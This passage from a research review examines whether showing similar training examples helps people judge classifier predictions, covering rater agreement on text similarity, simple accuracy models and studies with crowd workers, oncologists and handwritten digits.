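The weights add up to 1, and each rater chooses them without stating them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that all raters agree the complaint about the Omni matches the deceptive example at 0.9 in tone and 0.3 in physical detail, and the genuine example at 0.1 and 0.8. A rater who puts 70 percent of the weight on tone scores the deceptive example 0.72 and the genuine one 0.31. A rater who puts 30 percent on tone scores them 0.48 and 0.59, and so labels the complaint genuine instead of deceptive.

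An obvious remedy is to tell raters which aspect of the texts to compare. Deshpande and colleagues built a collection of 18,908 items, each with two image captions, a condition stating the aspect to compare, and a similarity score from 1 to 5. For example, captions about a windsurfer and a surfer score 5 for "the base of the object", because both stand on a board, but 1 for the way it is propelled. On a sample of 100 items, three raters reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This is a good result, because the measure counts a 4 and a 5 as a complete disagreement. Agreement was easier, however, because workers had written the conditions to make each pair either clearly similar or clearly dissimilar.

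Later work found less agreement. Tu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistically Conditioned Semantic Textual Similarity*, had people score 150 of the items again under the original guidelines. Only 40 percent of the new scores matched the old ones exactly, and the correlation was about 0.50. Some conditions were vague, such as "the table", which could mean the table's type, shape or size. Others, such as whether two captions mention the same number of people, had a yes-or-no answer that did not fit a five-point scale. Raters also differed in how much they inferred from a text, for example, whether a toilet and a sink imply a bathroom.

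Tu and colleagues then rescored 2,834 items under stricter rules and changed 55 percent of the scores, though some of those changes must come from the rules themselves. Telling readers what to compare removes one source of disagreement, but the instruction has to be precise. "Compare how each guest describes the layout of the room" would leave less for the reader to interpret than "compare the writing".

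### Does one person give the same answer twice?

To test consistency directly, researchers would have the same people rate the same texts again some weeks later and compare their answers. None of these studies reports such a test. Bär and colleagues repeated the ratings, but with new people.

If people's random errors are unrelated, two people can't agree with each other more closely, on average, than they would agree with themselves, so agreement between people sets a lower limit on their own consistency. Agirre and colleagues must therefore have been quite consistent in rating sentences, with correlations of roughly 0.85 or more between a first and a second attempt. The low agreement on psychology abstracts could come from readers whose answers vary from day to day or from readers with firm but different opinions, so it doesn't show how consistent each reader was.

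The closest example of repeated judgements is in *Analogies and Feature Attributions for Model Agnostic Explanation of Similarity Learners* (Ramamurthy, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2022). In that study, 41 participants, most with a background in data science, engineering or business analytics, guessed whether a model would classify two sentences as similar, somewhat similar or dissimilar. Each of ten sentence pairs appeared three times, with a different explanation each time. Some explanations marked important words, while others showed three more sentence pairs and the model's output for each.

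One participant wrote that it "took me awhile" to work out how to tell "similar" from "somewhat similar", and sometimes wanted to answer "similar" but switched to "somewhat similar" because the three examples had that label. Another noticed that the same pair "gets rated as different results due to different examples". A third went back and redid the first ten questions after getting used to the task. A fourth had trouble when all the examples were dissimilar, because you can point out many differences "without telling me what you consider are similar", which is close to Goodman's complaint.

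These comments show that participants' answers depended on the examples they saw, but participants were guessing a model's output rather than giving their own judgment. It was often sensible for them to set aside an intuition and follow the model's past outputs. When they saw examples selected by Ramamurthy and colleagues' method, they guessed correctly more than 80 percent of the time.

Deshpande and colleagues' data also show signs of inconsistency. *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement* (2025) points to two items in which raters had to compare the ages of a "man" and a "boy". One received a low score and the other a moderate one. Different people may have scored them, so this does not prove that anyone changed their mind.

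### When people agree on the wrong thing

Bär and colleagues asked their three raters of news stories to explain their scores. Two had considered only content, while the third had also considered structure, such as both stories giving an introduction, then a quotation and then someone's reaction. Nobody mentioned style, because the stories were all written in much the same way. In a second test, with ten pairs of articles from Wikipedia and its simple-English edition, three raters scored style and content separately and had no difficulty telling them apart. People can evidently judge style, but they may not think of it unless it stands out or someone asks.

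Which of these matters depends on the task. Bär and colleagues point out that two novels by Tolstoy can have different plots, people and places. A reader trying to identify the author should ignore those differences and look at the style. The cues to deception that Lai and Tan mention, such as sensory language, are also partly stylistic, so readers who agree about the content can all miss them.

People can agree closely because they all take the same shortcut. Bär and colleagues tested 30 sentence pairs, which were dictionary definitions of pairs of nouns such as "cemetery" and "graveyard". When asked why the sentences were close in meaning, people mentioned only relations between the nouns. The scores for the sentences correlated at 0.94 with scores for the nouns alone. Comparing only the nouns gave sensible answers for these sentences, but it would fail on a task where the rest of the sentence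 determined the label.

Raters in these collections had no label to predict, so the collections can't show how often an agreed judgement would mislead. They do show that making readers more consistent is not enough, because readers who all compare the reviews by content will make the same mistakes.

### What unreliable judgements cost

Suppose a screen shows one example from each class, and the reader adopts the label of whichever seems closer. Let q be the chance that the nearer example, by the designer's measure, has the right label. Let p be the chance that the reader picks the nearer one. If the two kinds of error are independent, accuracy has the same form as in the earlier formula for Lai and Tan's experiment, where q described the example that the *reader* found closer:

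accuracy = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p).

The table gives the results for some invented values. It is only an illustration, since Lai and Tan measured neither number.

| Chance that the reader picks the nearer example (p) | q = 0.6 | q = 0.75 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 58% | 70% | 82% |
| 0.7 | 54% | 60% | 66% |
| 0.6 | 52% | 55% | 58% |

The formula is equivalent to accuracy = 0.5 + 2(q − 0.5)(p − 0.5). The reader's advantage over a coin toss is a product, so it is small if either factor is close to zero. When q is 0.75, a reader who picks the nearer example 60 percent of the time gets only a fifth of the advantage of a reader who always picks it. When q is 0.5, accuracy stays at 0.5 however carefully the reader compares the texts.

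Correlations give a rough idea of realistic values for p. If ratings follow a bell curve, two judges whose scores correlate at r will put two randomly chosen pairs of texts in the same order with probability 0.5 + arcsin(r) ÷ π, with the angle in radians. Westerman and colleagues compared each person's ratings with those of a program that counts short strings of letters. At the best string length for each set, the correlations averaged between 0.29 and 0.57, which corresponds to agreeing on the order 59 to 69 percent of the time. Agreement might be higher with a representation from a modern language model, but it might be lower for two nearest neighbours, which are harder to tell apart than two random pairs.

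Values in this range could account for the 54.4 percent that Lai and Tan's workers scored with examples. That score corresponds to a p of 0.59 if q was 0.75, and to a p of 0.72 if q was 0.6. Both figures hold only if the workers read the examples, and many probably did not read them closely.

Independence is a strong assumption. With q at 0.75 and p at 0.7, accuracy could be anywhere from 45 to 95 percent, depending on when the reader rejects the nearer example. A reader who knows something about fake reviews might reject it mostly when its label is wrong, and would then be more accurate than the figure in the table. If tone misleads the reader, they might reject it mostly when its label is right, and could do worse than guessing.

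## What happens when the examples do not look relevant to the reader?

The nearest neighbour is nearest only by the model's measure of distance, and a reader may see no resemblance in it at all. Passing over it may therefore be reasonable, although this report has so far counted that as a mistake.

### Why a near neighbour can look unrelated

During training, a classifier learns to encode whatever helps it predict the labels, and it can discard the rest. For the sentence pairs that Su and colleagues used, the task is to judge whether one sentence implies the other, so encoding how the sentences relate helps much more than encoding whether they are about packages or tongues. The distance between two encodings then combines their remaining differences into one number.

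Suppose, with invented numbers, that pair X differs from the new case by 1 in topic and 4 in how its sentences relate, while pair Y differs by 6 in topic and 1 in relation. The distances are √(1² + 4²) = 4.1 for X and √(6² + 1²) = 6.1 for Y, so X is nearer. If training shrinks differences in topic to a tenth, the distances become √(0.1² + 4²) = 4.0 for X and √(0.6² + 1²) = 1.2 for Y. Y is now the nearest neighbour, although it is about something else. Printing the distance beside it wouldn't help, because a reader can't tell which differences produced the number.

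The table paraphrases five of the cases that Su and colleagues print. The predictions come from their five-neighbour vote. In the first three rows, an arrow separates the two sentences of a pair.

| New case | Prediction | Nearest neighbour | Neighbour's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two women embrace while holding to-go packages → two women hold packages | Implied (right) | Two boys show off their blue tongues → boys show their tongues | Implied |
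| A man sings beside a woman playing an accordion → he plays a saxophone | Contradicted (right) | A woman plays an accordion on some steps → someone plays a piano | Contradicted |
| A woman works on papers at her desk → a young lady is busy in an office | Neither (right) | A man lifts a young boy into the sky → a father holds his son in the air | Implied |
| Mentally disabled people deserve the same respect as anyone | Benign (right) | Almost the same sentence | Benign |
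| Government should not provide services for people who cannot help themselves | Benign (wrong) | Society should not have to provide for people who cannot provide for themselves | Harmful |

The packages and the tongues have only structural similarity. The accordion pairs are easier, because they share a subject as well as a relation.

The father and son are the oddest match. The two pairs are close in structure, because in both the second sentence adds something that the first doesn't establish. The woman may be neither young nor busy, and the man may not be the boy's father. By the standard applied to the woman, the neighbour's label should arguably be "neither" too. A reader who trusted that label would give up a correct answer, and one who saw only a man lifting a child would probably ignore the example.

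The last two rows come from a task of detecting toxic statements, where the neighbours have the same topic as the new cases and almost the same wording. This is probably because whether a statement is harmful depends largely on what it says about whom, so the topic helps to predict the label. Su and colleagues assume that readers will see why a neighbour is relevant, and they expect more powerful language models to produce representations closer to human judgement. They have not tested either idea on users, and a few printed cases can't show how often neighbours look irrelevant, as in the example of the boys' tongues.

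### Training a model on what people find similar

Liu and colleagues, whose butterfly experiment showed that an accurate classifier can pick neighbours worse than random ones, tried to remove the mismatch during training. They added a penalty for disagreeing with people's answers about which of two pictures looks more like a third:

penalty = max(0, distance to the chosen picture − distance to the rejected picture + 1).

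If the chosen picture is at distance 2 and the rejected one at 2.5, the penalty is 0.5. It falls to zero once the rejected picture is at least one unit further away than the chosen one. This penalty counted as much as the usual one for predicting a wrong label, so a single representation had to serve both purposes. Neighbours from a separate model trained only on the human answers might have looked more convincing, but Liu and colleagues call showing them persuasion, because they would have had nothing to do with how the classifier reached its prediction.

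A simulation helps separate the mismatch from other problems. Liu and colleagues used drawings of invented insects whose label depended on head and body size, while tail length and texture were irrelevant. A simulated person compared the insects using a fixed weighting of the four features and always copied the label of the example that seemed closer.

| How often the person's own nearest neighbour has the right label | Accuracy with the classifier's neighbours | Accuracy with neighbours matched to the person |
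|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.3% | 75.9% |
| 80% | 89.9% | 90.1% |
| 83% | 89.6% | 92.8% |
| 92% | 89.7% | 94.9% |
| 100% | 92.9% | 100% |

In the bottom row, the classifier was always right and the person's own sense of similarity never led to a wrong label. The person still made mistakes 7 percent of the time with the classifier's neighbours, because the person and the classifier measured distance differently. In the top row, the person looked only at tails and texture, and matched neighbours made almost no difference. Examples that look more similar therefore help to the extent that apparent similarity predicts the label. It does for butterflies, but fake hotel reviews are probably closer to the top of the table.

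In the experiments with real people, matched neighbours raised accuracy on butterflies by almost 35 points, yet they hardly looked more similar. Thirty people compared the two models' choices of neighbour from the new picture's own class and preferred the matched one only 53 percent of the time. For chest X-rays the figure was 52 percent, which is indistinguishable from chance. These comparisons left out the example from the other class, which probably accounted for much of the gain, since a confusing example from the wrong class does as much harm as a poor one from the right class.

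Liu and colleagues also tested pairs chosen to push people towards the classifier's prediction, with the nearest example from the predicted class and the most distant one from the other class. With the matched representation, people's accuracy rose to 97.8 percent on butterflies and 90.0 percent on X-rays. The classifier was right about 97 percent of the time, so steering people towards its answer was bound to raise their scores. The same pairs would mislead people whenever the classifier was wrong, and Liu and colleagues advise against using them in practice.

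Nobody in these experiments read any text. Repeating the training with hotel reviews would require people to read three reviews for every question. At the earlier estimate of 112.5 seconds for three reviews, 4,000 questions would take 125 hours of reading alone. The low agreement on texts about a single subject also suggests the answers would be much noisier than for butterflies.

### Oncologists and the patients on the screen

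Experts can find examples irrelevant too. Anjara, Janik and colleagues (2023), in *Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols*, asked ten oncologists at a Madrid hospital to think aloud as they looked at a prototype. The system estimated the risk that a patient's early-stage lung cancer would return and explained the estimate with influential examples, two or three earlier patients from the training data. The doctors saw a simple case, first with the risk score alone and then with the explanation. They also saw a complex case with both at once.

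Seven of the ten doctors said the explanation confused or misled them, and only three understood the idea behind it. One said, "I don't understand what does including another case provide." Another rejected the comparison in the complex case because the two patients had received different treatment and surgery. Some doctors mistakenly thought the score was based on the few patients displayed, when the system had learned from more than a thousand, and some thought the system was merely repeating the hospital's records.

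The doctors' expertise, which should make cases easier to compare, also made the mismatches obvious. One doctor objected that the screen listed heart disease without its severity, so the a patient's condition could be serious or well controlled. Only half of the doctors called the system overwhelming, so the amount of information probably did not cause all of the confusion.

Some reactions were favourable. One doctor found the screen clearer when it showed the other patients, because she or he could see what the patients had in common and how they differed. Most of the doctors did not think the score was enough by itself, and four of the ten considered the system useful as it was.

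Seven out of ten is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent. All the doctors worked in the same department, most were speaking a second language, and the model was only 68 percent accurate. Anjara and colleagues showed them no other kind of explanation, so a list of the most important risk factors might have confused them as much, although several asked for one. The study recorded reactions, so it can't show whether the examples would have led to worse decisions.

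### Dodge's case against showing neighbours

*Position: The Case Against Case-Based Explanation* (Dodge, 2022) argues that designers should generally avoid explaining decisions with similar training cases. One reason is that the distance between cases is only weakly related to meaning. A large change to a case may not affect the decision if the case is far from the boundary between two classes, but a change of the same size can reverse the decision near the boundary. A reader who learns that two cases are close doesn't know whether they are near the boundary.

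Missing information makes this worse. Dodge's example is a car insurer that knows a customer's driving history but not how much they drink. Suppose customer A differs from a new customer by 2 in driving history and 2 in drinking, while customer B differs by 1 in driving history and 5 in drinking. If the insurer knows both facts, A is nearer, at a distance of √8 ≈ 2.8 compared with √26 ≈ 5.1 for B. If it knows only the driving history, B is nearer, at 1 compared with 2. Dodge concedes that missing information probably harms every kind of explanation, but expects it to do the most harm to those that depend on distance. Hotel reviews are an extreme case because the label depends on whether the writer stayed at the hotel, and that fact is never in the text.

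Dodge's second charge is that the explanation is usually unsound, meaning that it contains something untrue about how the model works. Most models do not consult neighbours. Lai and Tan's classifier added up word weights, so a similar review underneath its prediction suggests a method that it did not use. (Dodge also points out that showing training cases can expose private information about the people in them.)

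An unsound explanation can contradict the prediction it is meant to explain, because the neighbours it shows may not have the outcome the model predicted. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) encountered this problem with a model that predicted whether criminal defendants in Florida would reoffend. Their explanations gave the number of people in the training data who were identical to the defendant on the five recorded attributes, and the share of them who had reoffended. For 16 percent of the test cases, fewer than half of these identical people had the outcome the model predicted.

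Such a contradiction doesn't prove that the model is wrong. Suppose 60 percent of people with a certain record reoffend, so "will reoffend" is the better prediction, and the training data contain ten people with that record. There is about a 17 percent chance that four or fewer of those ten reoffended. This figure is close to 16 percent only by coincidence, as the real groups varied in size. The model also learns from thousands of people with slightly different records, so it may be a better guide than the ten who match exactly.

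### Do people find these explanations unfair?

Dodge also argues that people dislike explanations of this kind, and cites two studies of fairness. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) invented decisions that went badly for someone, such as a refused loan or a frozen bank account, and explained them in four styles. The explanations described a similar earlier customer, the influence of each attribute, the changes that would have altered the decision, or statistics about groups of people. In the results Dodge quotes, participants found the explanation based on a similar customer less appropriate and the decision process less fair, most consistently when compared with the style that described changes.

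This happened mainly when the same people saw several styles of explanation. When they saw only one, differences between the scenarios outweighed any effect of the explanation. People may therefore be content with a similar case until they see other styles. The customers were also fictional, so the study doesn't show how people would react to similar cases from a real model.

Dodge and colleagues did use a real model, and they tested the same four explanation styles on more than 160 crowd workers. The workers again judged the explanation by similar cases to be the least fair. One complained that the system had compared a defendant with only 22 identical people, little more than half of whom had reoffended.

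That complaint may have been justified. The model was only 67 percent accurate, and one version was trained on data with a known racial bias. Dodge and colleagues had also deliberately included many borderline cases, in which a different race would have changed the prediction, and similar people are likely to provide only weak evidence for such predictions. When planning the study, they saw a strength of this style in that a low percentage of supporting cases could expose a borderline decision. A low fairness rating can mean either that an explanation is bad or that it has revealed a bad decision, and we can't tell which from the ratings alone.

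### When the neighbour contradicts the prediction

The same reply applies to self-refuting explanations. Su and colleagues argue that a neighbour with the wrong label can help people understand a model's failures. For instance, the neighbour of the misjudged toxic statement gives a reader good reason to doubt the prediction. Chen and colleagues' screens included neighbours that the model had got wrong, which served as a related warning.

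A warning is less useful the more often it is false. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases, and the nearest neighbour's label contradicts it in 8 of its 20 errors and 8 of its 80 correct answers. A contradiction then raises the chance of an error from 20 to 50 percent, so it is a good reason to look more closely. But if there are only two labels, a reader who overruled the model at every contradiction would correct eight errors and introduce eight new ones. To improve on the model's accuracy, the reader must tell correct contradictions from false ones. Su and colleagues print one of each, since the neighbour's label was right for the toxic statement and wrong for the example about the woman at her desk.

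They also mention that a designer could show only the neighbours that agree with the vote. This would make the screen look more coherent, but it would have hidden the warning about the toxic statement.

Using a model that decides by its neighbours answers the charge of unsoundness more directly. Dodge accepts that the explanation is then sound. Su and colleagues point out that neither fairness study used such a model, and their own results suggest that switching to one has little effect on accuracy. When they replaced the last step of three language models with the five-neighbour vote, accuracy on the two tasks rose or fell by less than one percentage point.

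However, the vote explains only the new classifier, and the original language model may have reached its answer differently. The explanation is also complete only if all five neighbours are shown, which for hotel reviews would mean five extra texts. A neighbour can also be a sound explanation without looking relevant. The example of the boys' tongues was sound by Dodge's standard because it counted in the vote, but readers may still find it baffling.

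### Influential examples in language models

Recent research on large language models has mostly looked for the training texts that influenced an output, and these texts can look even stranger. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven models. Each method relies on a text's effect on training, the model's internal state, a separate model's representations, or shared words alone. Methods of different types often disagreed about which of two training texts mattered more. Apart from those based on shared words and those based on separate representations, no two types predicted each other's choice more than 65 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The examples a reader sees may therefore depend heavily on the designer's choice of method.

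Schoenegger and Roth also inspected some of the neighbours by hand. Three quite different methods sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements of the model's knowledge cutoff date. Both are special responses that the model has learned to give, separate from solving ordinary tasks, although they share no topic.

An example that looks irrelevant can reveal an unexpected influence on the model. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, asked models a question and then the probability that their answer was correct. For each answer, they retrieved ten training texts that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a probability. In one model with 13 billion parameters, the texts matching the probability request had the greater estimated influence in 56 percent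 of comparisons. In two smaller models, the texts matching the question and answer had the greater estimated influence in 54 and 59 percent of comparisons.

When one model answered a question about the genre of Foxy Brown, the text that most influenced its stated confidence was about confidence and had nothing to do with her. A developer could learn from this that the model may have learned to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. Someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right learns much less from the example, and might reasonably take it for a malfunction.

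An example that looks irrelevant may sometimes be an error by the method that selected it. In *Select or Project?*, Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) tested whether a method based on training effects could pick out the original of a reworded training example from five candidates. It succeeded 99.3 percent of the time. When the model wrote its own answer to the reworded question, the method found the original only 21.8 percent of the time, barely above the 20 percent expected from guessing. A new answer may depend more on other training texts than on the one with the same question, so not every miss is clearly an error. But users want explanations of what the model itself wrote, and this was the only check available for those explanations.

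*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports better agreement with the true influence of training texts, which it measured by retraining models from scratch. None of the tests in these four papers involves a person trying to use the examples, which is an old gap in this field. Dodge quotes a survey by Keane and Kenny, who reviewed 1,102 papers on explaining models by example and found fewer than five with adequate user tests.

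## When have shown examples helped, and when have they misled?

The best evidence that examples can help comes from Chen and colleagues, whose participants judged incomes and biographies with two nearest neighbours shown. They were right about 71 percent of the time on both tasks, at least ten percentage points more than on their own. They also beat the model on both tasks, including the biography task, which used text. This is called complementary performance, and nobody in Lai and Tan's experiment came close to it.

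### Two tasks and two kinds of explanation

Twenty-six people took part, 13 on each task. After five practice cases with feedback, each person judged 16 cases alone and then judged the same 16 again with the model's prediction, this time thinking aloud. Eight of the cases came with a feature-based explanation, which was a bar chart of the attributes' weights for incomes and coloured words for biographies. Each of the other eight came with two nearest neighbours, shown with their true labels and the model's predictions for them. The biographies were of people in five professions, such as surgeon and teacher.

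| Task | People alone | With feature-based explanations | With examples | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% | 62.5% |
| Biographies | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% | 62.5% |

The gain from examples was statistically significant for biographies (p = 0.04) and fell just short of significance for incomes (p = 0.07). Feature-based explanations produced no reliable gain on either task. People must have done more than copy the nearest neighbour's label, because copying would have worked only about as well as judging alone.

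Chen and colleagues also report how many decisions were right when the model was right and when it was wrong. Across the two tasks combined, people were correct in 114 of 130 decisions with examples when the model was right, and in the same number with feature-based explanations. People's accuracy differed only on the model's errors, where they were right in 34 of 78 decisions with examples and 16 of 78 with feature-based explanations.

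The people who got 34 right with examples got 38 right when they judged the same cases alone, so the examples didn't help them catch more of the model's errors. The overall gain came from accepting correct advice, and the advantage of examples was that people could do this without also accepting most of the bad advice. By contrast, one participant said the coloured words led them to "scan the pink, scan the blue" instead of reading the biography.

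### A warning that requires no comparison

Some screens showed that the model had been wrong about both neighbours. A reader can see this by comparing their labels with the model's predictions, without reading the neighbours or judging how similar they are. The next table combines the two tasks and groups the decisions made with examples by the model's accuracy on the neighbours.

| Model's predictions for the two neighbours | People right when the model was right | People right when the model was wrong |
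|---|---|---|
| Both right | 87 of 93 | 9 of 33 |
| One right, one wrong | 27 of 37 | 5 of 22 |
| Both wrong | No such cases | 20 of 23 |

In this sample, whenever the model had failed on both neighbouring examples, its prediction was also wrong. People acted on this warning in 20 of 23 decisions, but they were right in only 14 of 55 decisions on the model's other errors. In the think-aloud recordings, most people whose own first judgement had been correct became eager to discredit the model once they noticed that it had failed on both examples, and they grew more confident in their own view.

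When the model had been right about one neighbour and wrong about the other, the warning was ambiguous, and people had to work out which neighbour the new case resembled more. Under the burden account, this is the judgement people find hard. According to Chen and colleagues, people reasoned about the differences more carefully than when the model had been right about both neighbours or wrong about both. But when the model was wrong about the new case, they reached the correct answer in only 5 of 22 decisions.

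A few people learned something by comparing the texts. One noticed that a new biography and both examples mentioned "sophisticated" art venues and that both examples described professors, and so correctly rejected the model's answer of "teacher". Another recognised an organisation mentioned in both the new biography and an example, realised it was related to teaching, and dropped a first guess of "psychologist". People picked up new cues like these more often from biographies than from income tables. Without the double warning, they were also right about more of the model's errors on biographies (10 of 29) than on incomes (4 of 26), but these numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion.

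The warning depends on the model making mistakes on its own training data, and many large neural networks fit their training data almost perfectly. Such a model would look right about nearly every neighbour, including the neighbours of cases it gets wrong. This experiment couldn't reveal that weakness. To avoid it, a designer would have to take the neighbours from labelled data the model had not trained on.

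### How far the gain carries over

Chen and colleagues call their statistics exploratory and ask readers to look at the trends instead of the p-values. With 13 people on each task, the examples affected only 104 decisions per task, and the gain was about a dozen decisions.

The participants were also unusual. The researchers recruited them through Twitter and the message boards of a large technology company. Almost three-quarters had graduate degrees, and 42 percent considered themselves experts in machine learning. People with that background know what it means when a model fails on similar cases, while crowd workers might not notice or care. The researchers found no effect of background, but with 26 participants they could have detected only a very large one.

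Chen and colleagues paid each participant $35 for about 45 minutes, regardless of their answers, and a moderator prompted anyone who went quiet. If people read an explanation only when it seems worth the effort, as the cost-benefit account holds, these participants had far more reason to read than someone earning pennies per review. Chen and colleagues accept that people who are not thinking aloud might engage less and that some of the effects could disappear. Participants had also already seen each case once before the examples appeared. A second look may help by itself, though it should have helped just as much with the bar charts and coloured words.

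The most important limit is the number of errors. The income model was right 80.8 percent of the time on new data and the biography model 75.4 percent, but the researchers deliberately chose six errors for every ten correct predictions so that they could study overreliance. This made the model easy to beat. If a is the model's accuracy, then

people's accuracy = a × (accuracy when the model is right) + (1 − a) × (accuracy when it is wrong).

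When people judged incomes with the help of examples, they were right in 90.8 percent of decisions where the model was right and 38.5 percent where it was wrong. At the model's real accuracy of 80.8 percent, they would be right in 0.808 × 90.8 + 0.192 × 38.5, or about 80.8 percent of decisions, the same as the model alone. For biographies, the same calculation gives 75.8 percent, against 75.4 for the model. Complementary performance therefore nearly disappears when the models make errors only as often as they normally did.

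The advantage over feature-based explanations remains after the correction, since people shown those explanations would score about 73 percent on each task. The calculation assumes that people would treat a more reliable model the same way, but they might well trust it more.

In the interviews, 11 participants preferred the feature-based explanations, 10 preferred the examples and 5 had no preference. Seven of the 11 who preferred feature-based explanations had done better with examples. They tended to say that the bar charts and highlights were easier to take in, and some liked having their attention guided. Chen and colleagues did not measure effort, but they suggest that examples may feel more demanding because they encourage deeper reasoning. If so, some of the effort is useful, and a designer who chose explanations by popularity could easily choose the less helpful kind.

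*Beyond Proxy Metrics* later repeated the experiment with 14 language models in place of people, comparing no advice, advice with feature weights and advice with two neighbours. On incomes, the results for four models ranked the three conditions exactly as the human results did, and the results for the other ten were closer to the human order than to its reverse. On biographies, the models did so well unaided that explanations had little room to help. This is weak support for the human result and no evidence about effort, because a language model can read two more biographies without getting tired or bored.

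### When the examples conceal the model's errors

Two much larger experiments did not find the same benefit. In *Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021), 782 people predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, and 561 predicted whether spruce and fir were the main trees in a patch of forest. Each person worked through 32 cases, first answering alone, then seeing the model's prediction and answering again. One group saw only the prediction. The others also saw nearest neighbours, counterfactuals or one of two kinds of feature-based explanation.

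According to Chen and colleagues, Wang and Yin found no evidence that examples improved decisions more than feature-based explanations did, and the examples were worse at helping people decide when to rely on the model. Chen and colleagues think their own result could differ because of how the examples were selected. Wang and Yin used only training cases that the model had got right, one from the class it had predicted and one from another class. Participants therefore never saw the model fail on a neighbouring case, which had been the most useful signal in the smaller study. Requiring one example from another class may also have produced poor matches.

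This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly, and the studies differ in other ways. Wang and Yin had far more participants, who did not think aloud. Their cases were also tables, which are easier to compare than texts, so the effort of reading is unlikely to explain why the examples did not help more.

People's prior knowledge of the subject also mattered. In a pilot study, 83 percent said they knew more about reoffending than about forests. *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, an extended version of the work with three experiments, reports that on a task people knew little about, many kinds of explanation did not improve their understanding of the model, help them recognize when it was uncertain, or bring their trust in line with its accuracy. On the more familiar task, explanations that showed how much each feature had contributed to a prediction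 worked best.

Examples can also make bad advice more convincing. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) compared rule-based and example-based explanations in a simulated system that advised people with diabetes. Both kinds seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong, and neither improved their decisions compared with no explanation. Showing similar hotel reviews beside a prediction had the same persuasive effect. Since rules had it too, the effect probably isn't specific to examples.

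### Choosing pictures to teach with

People can take in several pictures at once, so if reading and comparing texts were the main obstacle, examples should work well with pictures.

Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, asked 631 crowd workers to each look at 150 photographs and predict which of two categories, such as "barn" or "flagpole", a classifier would choose for each one. Some workers saw two example pictures from each category, some saw heatmaps of the parts that mattered most to the classifier, and some saw both or neither.

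The researchers selected the examples with a simulated learner, a program that stands in for the person. It sees the four examples and estimates the chance that the photograph belongs to the category the classifier chose:

probability = fit to that category's examples ÷ (fit to that category's examples + fit to the other category's examples).

This has the same form as Medin and Schaffer's rule. If the photograph's fit to the two flagpoles is 0.6 and its fit to the two barns is 0.1, the probability is 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.86. Yang and colleagues called a set of examples helpful if it scored above 0.8. For comparison, they used sets with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, which they called random.

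Having examples made no reliable difference on average, either when the classifier was right (p = 0.11) or when it was wrong (p = 0.49). Helpful sets did better than random ones, but only on photographs the classifier got right. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the helpful sets, because about half of the "random" ones pointed the simulated learner towards the wrong prediction. It still shows that the choice of examples matters, since both groups saw four pictures and differed only in which pictures they saw.

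Without an explanation, people mostly assumed that the classifier would label photographs as they would. They correctly predicted its behaviour for 85.3 percent of the photographs it got right, but only 32.5 percent of those it got wrong. With helpful examples and heatmaps together, these figures were 78.9 and 44.0 percent. The heatmaps seem to explain the better prediction of errors, since in the full data they made people more willing to believe that the classifier had made a mistake, while examples mostly confirmed correct answers. Examples were most useful when the categories were unfamiliar and the classifier was right, perhaps because they showed people what the categories looked like.

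The task was to predict the classifier's answers, so examples that lead someone to its wrong answers count as helpful. The same examples would mislead people making a real decision, although here the helpful sets had no reliable effect on the cases the classifier got wrong.

People finished the 150 photographs in about 15 minutes, or six seconds each, often with five pictures on the screen. Merely showing examples did not help, even though people worked this fast and had so little to read. Reading five hotel reviews of 150 words each would take more than three minutes.

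### Familiar and unfamiliar digits

In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) varied whether people knew the material while keeping the amount of it the same. They showed 96 English speakers handwritten digits that a neural network had classified, each beside its three nearest training images. Half were the ordinary digits 0 to 9, and half were visually similar digits from Kannada, a language of southern India whose numerals the participants did not know. Participants first saw a typical image of each digit, then rated how much they agreed with each classification.

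People recognised almost all of the network's correct answers as correct for familiar digits, and 90 percent for Kannada digits. They spotted 77 percent of its errors with familiar digits but only 43 percent with Kannada digits. On a scale where 5 meant strong agreement that the classification was correct, they rated Kannada errors 3.15 on average, leaning slightly towards accepting them.

A person who doesn't know Kannada can see that two symbols look alike but can't tell whether a small loop is a quirk of handwriting or makes the symbol a different number. People couldn't learn this from the neighbours. They also spent about 15.4 seconds on errors in both scripts, so they didn't make up for the unfamiliar script by taking longer. A novice reading hotel reviews has a similar problem, though this task involved no reading.

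Research on expertise offers a way to reconcile this with cognitive load. Ford and Keane suggest that experts group the details of a familiar symbol into a single chunk. A novice would then have more separate pieces of information to handle in the same picture, and would find it harder to compare four pictures. The equal times don't support that idea, but they don't rule it out, since people may have given up at the same point.

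Everyone in the experiment saw examples, so it can't show whether the examples helped, did nothing or did harm. Ford and Keane cite an earlier study of familiar digits that included a group without explanations. In that study, people who saw nearest neighbours still recognised the network's errors as errors but judged them *less* incorrect, apparently because the neighbours made the mistakes look more reasonable.

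Satisfaction was again a poor guide to whether the examples helped. Participants rated the examples as more helpful for correct classifications than for errors, even though they needed help with the errors. Ford and Keane suspect that people call an explanation helpful when the case is easy.

### Pictures that changed what people saw

The clearest case of examples misleading people comes from *Won't You See My Neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022). In its experiment, 149 crowd workers were asked whether each of 60 photographs had to do with baseball, and whether a classifier would label it that way. After each answer, they learned how the classifier had labelled the photograph. For the last 40 photographs, one group also saw each image's four nearest neighbours in the classifier's representation.

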